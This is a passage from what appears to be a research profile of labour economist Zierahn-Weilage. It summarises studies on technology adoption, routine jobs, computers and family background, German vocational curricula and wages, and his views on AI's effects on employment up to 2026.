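Something like this happened in Germany. The average frontier adopter slightly increased its share of routine workers, although the change is too small to distinguish from zero. Differences between the three groups contributed almost nothing. Nearly all of the frontier adopters' contribution came from differences among them. Large adopters reduced their routine share while small ones did not, as in the example. Adopters that already had few routine workers also grew faster, which lowers the routine share of the workforce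 even if no firm replaces anybody.

Arntz and colleagues found that differences in equipment, pay or the make-up of the workforce did not explain why large adopters behaved differently. It did seem to matter whether managers saw that the skills they needed were changing and that their staff would need training. This fits the view that new technology benefits a firm only when it also reorganises work and trains people, which a large firm can probably do more easily. Adopters with few routine workers still grew faster, whatever other factors the researchers took into account.

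These are still comparisons between firms that chose their own technology. A well-run firm may buy cloud software, train its staff and grow without the software causing the growth. The survey contains only about 170 frontier adopters, and the large ones that account for much of the result are a fraction of those. The study leaves out firms founded after 2011 and firms that closed before 2016, so it can't show whether new firms start with fewer routine jobs or whether firms with many routine jobs close. A company that moves its routine work from one site to another also appears in the data as two firms that developed differently.

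The study has since appeared in the *Journal of Economic Behavior and Organization* as *Frontier Technology Adopters and the Aggregate Decline of Routine Jobs* (Arntz, Genz and colleagues, 2026). It uses the same 1,660 firms and reaches the same result, but puts more emphasis on the finding that frontier technology replaces routine work only in large firms and in firms that had little routine work to begin with. In an earlier summary of the working paper, which already had the new title, Arntz, Genz and colleagues also warned against drawing conclusions about the whole economy from what happens inside firms.

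That warning also applies to the European study, which assumes a single representative firm in each region that replaces routine workers with machines. The regional total may still be right, since it doesn't depend on which firms cut the jobs. But the German results make it doubtful that the typical firm behaves like the insurance company with its claims software, at least with the technologies that were new in 2016.

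## Skills, inequality and his views on AI, 2019 to 2026

After moving to Utrecht in 2019, Zierahn-Weilage used two projects on Germany to study what happens to individual workers, which job counts don't show. In one, he and his co-authors examined whether computers reduced the advantage of having educated parents. In the other, they followed the wages of apprentices and older workers after their occupation got a new training curriculum.

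### Computers and the advantage of educated parents

In *Computers as Stepping Stones?*, Arntz, Lipowski and colleagues (2022) found that around 1990, West German workers whose parents both lacked the Abitur, the school certificate that gives access to university, earned less than workers with the same level of schooling who had a parent with the certificate. The gap was about 5% among workers who had the Abitur themselves and about 9% among those who did not. Both gaps had closed by the early 2000s. In the meantime, the share of workers who used mainly computer-based tools rose from 16% in 1992 to 38% in 1999.

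Computers may weaken the advantage that parents can give their children at work. Parents can pass on knowledge of an occupation and introduce their children to the right people. When computers change the work, that knowledge becomes outdated and the contacts may lose value. Even if parents' help stays as useful as before, it matters relatively less when employers start paying more for a worker's own skills.

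To test this, Arntz and colleagues used a household survey that has followed people's jobs and wages every year since 1984 and also asks about their parents' schooling. They combined it with surveys of about 30,000 employees each, who named their main working tool. They used these answers to calculate the share of computer users in each of 62 occupations between 1986 and 2012.

Many other things changed in those years, including the number of people with the Abitur. The most demanding version of the analysis therefore looks only at how the wages of people who stay in the same occupation develop. In simplified form, it is

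ln(wage) = a × Tech + b × (P × Tech) + person-in-occupation effect + other controls

Tech is the occupation's share of computer users three years earlier, and P is 1 if neither parent has the Abitur and 0 otherwise. The person-in-occupation effect absorbs everything about a worker that stays the same while they remain in the occupation, including talents that surveys don't record. The controls include yearly changes common to everyone with less educated parents. After these adjustments, *b* is the extra wage growth of workers with less educated parents in occupations where computers spread faster.

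For workers with the Abitur, *b* is 0.20, so if the share of computer users in an occupation rises by 10 percentage points, those with less educated parents gain about 2% more than their colleagues. For workers without the Abitur, Arntz and colleagues found no clear effect. They suspect that computers made some of these workers' jobs simpler, so that skill earned them no more than before.

Because some other change might have affected the same occupations that adopted computers, Arntz and colleagues also predicted computer use from how much routine office work and analysis an occupation involved at the start, combined with the spread of computers in all other occupations. This gave a similar but less precise estimate of 2.3%. To check whether people had chosen their occupations because they expected computers to spread, they kept only those who had started by 1990, and the effect became stronger.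 Growth in the size of an occupation did not explain the effect either. Offshoring is harder to exclude, because work that suits computers is often also easy to move abroad. They argue against it on the grounds that German trade with China and Eastern Europe began to grow rapidly only in the early 2000s. They also concede that their method can't separate the effect of computers from that of the new ways of organising work that came with them.

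The gap came mostly from promotion. People from both kinds of family started an occupation on similar pay. In occupations with little computer use, workers who had the Abitur but whose parents did not earned roughly 20% less than their colleagues after ten years. Over twenty years, those colleagues were almost twice as likely to reach a management position. In occupations with heavy computer use, the two groups progressed at a similar rate.

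Computers also seem to have made it easier for people with less educated parents to enter some occupations. Where the share of computer users rose by 10 percentage points, the share of these people among workers with the Abitur rose by about four points, mainly in occupations that involve a lot of analysis. Occupations that depend on dealing with people seem to have become harder for them to enter, perhaps because children of educated parents learn the expected manners at home.

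Without holding schooling constant, people with less educated parents earned 18% less in 1989 and 12% less in 2012. Of this fall of 6.9 percentage points, 5.8 came from the shrinking gap among workers without the Abitur and only 1.6 from the gap among those with it. But the evidence that computers helped is convincing only for workers with the Abitur, the minority of disadvantaged workers who had made it through the most selective schools. Arntz and colleagues concluded that computers contributed significantly to the overall decline, which is more than their strictest estimates support.

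The final version of *Computers as Stepping Stones?* appeared in the *Journal of Labor Economics* in 2025, with the same main conclusions. One of the theories behind it implies that family background should regain importance once everyone can use a technology. It had not done so by 2012, which Lipowski called remarkable in ZEW's *Technological Change Promoted Equal Opportunities in the Labour Market*.

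### How training curricula follow technology

Over the past five decades, about 70% of the German workforce had vocational training and 12% had a degree. Apprentices usually spend three or four days a week at a firm and the rest at school, for about three years. Under a 1969 law, nearly all of this training follows legally binding national curricula, so one can look up what an electrician who started training in 1985 had to learn.

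For *Expertise at Work* (2025), Salomons, vom Baur and Zierahn-Weilage collected 756 of these curricula, covering 492 training occupations between 1971 and 2021. In 1992, for example, trainee process control technicians had to practise joining parts with screws, nuts and washers. The 2003 curriculum required them to install operating systems, connect computers to networks and solve problems in a team.

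To find out whether technology drives such changes, Salomons and colleagues measured how closely each curriculum resembles the texts of important patents:

1. They select US patents that differ from earlier ones but resemble later ones, which suggests that other inventors built on them. The top 10% of each year count as breakthroughs.
2. They turn every patent and curriculum into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its vocabulary. Words that people use in similar contexts have similar numbers, and words that distinguish a text from others get more weight.
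3. They calculate the cosine similarity of each pair, (a · b) / (|a| |b|), where a and b are the two vectors. It is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction. They then subtract each patent's median similarity, so that patents in very technical language are not at a disadvantage.
4. They keep the 15% most similar pairs and count how many patents from 20 to 25 years earlier belong to each curriculum.

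The curriculum for travel agents, for instance, is closest to a patent for a computer travel planning system. The long delay makes it unlikely that the curricula influenced the patents. It also fits the data, in which breakthroughs hardly affect curricula for the first 15 years but clearly do after about 20.

Curricula with many linked digital patents change sooner. Among curricula that changed at some point, about 60% of those with many linked patents had been updated fifteen years after first appearing in the data, compared with 30% of the others. In the full data, one standard deviation more exposure to digital technology raises the yearly chance of an update by about a third, from an average of 3.8%.

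Salomons and colleagues used the same kind of text comparison to score how routine each curriculum is, adding up its similarity to descriptions of two types of routine task and subtracting its similarity to three types of non-routine task. Between 1976 and 2021, the training of German apprentices became much less routine. Two-thirds of this shift came from new content within occupations, and the rest from young people choosing different occupations. Adding new material contributed more than removing old material.

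The wages of people who went through the training are an important check, because a curriculum can mention software without anyone learning to use it.

### Who gains from new skills and who pays for them

Salomons and colleagues studied 365 curriculum updates. For each, they compared apprentices who started in the five years before the change with those who started after it, using apprentices in occupations whose curriculum stayed the same as a control group. In their first five working years, people with the new training earned up to 3.3% more per day. The gain exceeded 5% in occupations highly exposed to digital technology and was about 2% in the others. The overall gain appeared only from the third cohort onwards, possibly because some firms were allowed to keep the old curriculum for a while.

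The apprentices' schooling, age and exam results did not change, which suggests that the modern curriculum did not simply attract better applicants. The new training did not take place in better-paying firms either. The result also held after allowing for the possibility that technology was already raising demand for the occupation.

But the gain shrinks by about two-thirds when Salomons and colleagues compare people who work for the same firm, so much of the benefit seems to come from getting a job at a better-paying firm. Older workers in the same occupations became more likely to move to lower-paying firms, so some of the newcomers' gain may have come at their expense.

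These older workers had been in the occupation full-time for at least five years when the curriculum changed. Five years later, those aged 35 to 44 earned 2.2% less than comparable workers in other occupations, those aged 45 to 54 earned 3.3% less, and those aged 55 to 65 earned 9.7% less. Workers under 35 did not lose earnings but changed occupation more often.

Salomons and colleagues see the losses as a sign that older skills had become obsolete. The largest figure needs some caution because the data contain daily pay but not hours, so a 60-year-old who goes part-time appears to have taken a wage cut. Allowing for the occupation's exposure to technology also reduces the loss in this age group to 7.5%.

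Even so, the gains and losses are clearly uneven. Young people acquire the new skills as part of an apprenticeship they would have done anyway. Their employers also invest 7% more in the first year of a new curriculum and 13% more in the second, which may make the new skills more productive. Someone who learned the occupation 30 years ago gets no new curriculum and has few working years left in which they could benefit from retraining. Salomons and colleagues call for retraining experienced workers, but they did not test whether it would restore their wages.

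The three economists keep these conclusions in the latest abstract, under the new title *The Supply of Expertise*, and add problem-solving to the skills that have become more important.

### His view of AI in 2024

Zierahn-Weilage set out his view of AI most fully in a 2024 review article with the economist Emilie Rademakers. They argued that faulty methods had led to greatly exaggerated predictions that half of all jobs are at risk, citing his work on the 9% estimate. They were equally unconvinced by economists who expect no harm from AI because earlier technologies did not permanently reduce demand for labour. Machines take over some tasks while people develop new ones, and only data can show which happens faster.

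Rademakers and Zierahn-Weilage judged that the overall effects on employment had been small and differed between countries. Automation had recently outpaced the creation of new tasks in the United States, whereas studies of Europe, including Zierahn-Weilage's own with Gregory and Salomons, found net gains. Robots reduced the demand for labour in the United States. In Germany new service jobs made up for the losses in manufacturing, and in France firms with robots grew but took work from competitors. They suggested that training and employment protection might explain such differences, but did not test this directly.

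They were more worried about the people who have to change jobs. When a firm automates, its existing staff become more likely to spend time out of work, especially older people and those with a medium level of education. People who lose jobs exposed to automation mostly find work only in very similar occupations, so too few move into the growing parts of the labour market.

Rademakers and Zierahn-Weilage were cautious about AI itself. Only a small though growing share of firms used it, mostly large ones with skilled staff. Employers were advertising for AI skills, but researchers had found no measurable effect on employment or wages. They concluded that AI had so far changed the content of work more than the amount. They noted that it might reduce non-routine office work, which earlier computers had mostly left to people.

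This was a fair summary of the research they had, but much of that research was already old. The main American figures came from a 2019 business survey and the German ones from the 2016 survey of firms. Both surveys predate ChatGPT, so they provide little evidence about how firms use language models.

For workers in routine jobs, the article recommends retraining, help with finding a job and temporary income support. It also recommends lasting investment in education, and help for smaller firms and for regions outside the leading cities to adopt new technology. The evidence behind these proposals mostly concerns the problems they address. Studies of job seekers show that people don't move easily into growing occupations, and studies of firms show that large companies adopt technology first. The article largely leaves open whether retraining or subsidies would change this.

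His later published remarks on AI are brief. In November 2025, he, Salomons and vom Baur wrote that AI's rapid progress strengthens the case for updating what people learn and for retraining those already in work.

### What the evidence of 2025 and 2026 adds

An indicator of AI's effects on employment from the ifo Institute, an economic research institute in Munich, shows falling employment among young people entering occupations highly exposed to AI, while overall employment remains stable. The stable total supports Rademakers and Zierahn-Weilage's view that the overall effects are limited, and the decline among young entrants fits their argument that a small average effect can hide large losses for some people.

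The same result casts doubt on their conclusion that AI hardly affects the amount of work. In the research they reviewed, much of the harm fell on older workers with a medium level of education, and in the curriculum study young people gained while their older colleagues lost, whereas with AI the first losses appear among the young. One possible reason is that the new apprentices brought skills their colleagues lacked, while today's entrants often start with the simpler tasks that AI can now do. In that case, updating curricula will help only if the new content covers work that employers still want beginners to do.

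Another difficulty is how slowly training changes. German curricula have lasted 15 years on average before an update, and an apprenticeship takes about three more. That was fast enough to benefit newcomers when the underlying inventions took two decades to reach the workplace, but language models have spread much faster.

The Dutch benefits agency UWV reports that AI is reducing job opportunities in several occupations. According to NL Times' *AI* (2026), AI was already replacing graphic designers, translators and copywriters in 2025, and opportunities also shrank in advertising and customer service in 2026. Losses in a few occupations can occur while overall employment stays stable. But copywriting is not routine work in the older sense, so these reports support the 2024 article's suggestion that AI might reach non-routine office work.

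The claim that firms make little use of AI has held up better than one might expect. In May 2026, the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung (2026) reported that the use of AI was not keeping up with its growing technical possibilities. This doesn't show that use is still as limited as in the surveys of 2016 and 2019, because it can grow quickly and still lag behind. But the gap does mean that the effects on employment so far are a poor guide to what happens once firms catch up.

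There is also reason to doubt that AI will help people with less educated parents as computers did. Arntz and colleagues expected similar effects from AI as long as it changes the mix of tasks in an occupation, but in their model the benefit comes from technology raising the reward for skill. ÖAW-ITA's *KI und Arbeitsmarkt* (2026), a briefing for the Austrian parliament, warns that qualified service jobs may come to require less skill. If that happens, a talented worker without family connections would have less to gain. Arntz and colleagues gave the same explanation for why computers had not helped workers without the Abitur.

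### Plans for the chair and the EU projects

In his new chair, Zierahn-Weilage wants to use machine learning to create new data and to connect sources that researchers have so far used separately. For example, he said when Utrecht University announced his appointment that he was linking the German curricula and patents to online job advertisements to find out where people's training doesn't match the work on offer. Comparing what apprentices have to learn with what employers want could reveal a gap long before the next curriculum update. He also plans to study globalisation and labour market institutions, and to teach students to use AI tools alongside methods for separating cause from coincidence.

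His two EU projects deal with inequality and skills as economies become greener and more digital. One of them, SkiLMeeT, helped fund the curriculum study. The shortage data he and Fumagalli provide for the project could help show which growing occupations displaced workers could realistically move into, a question the 2024 article left open.
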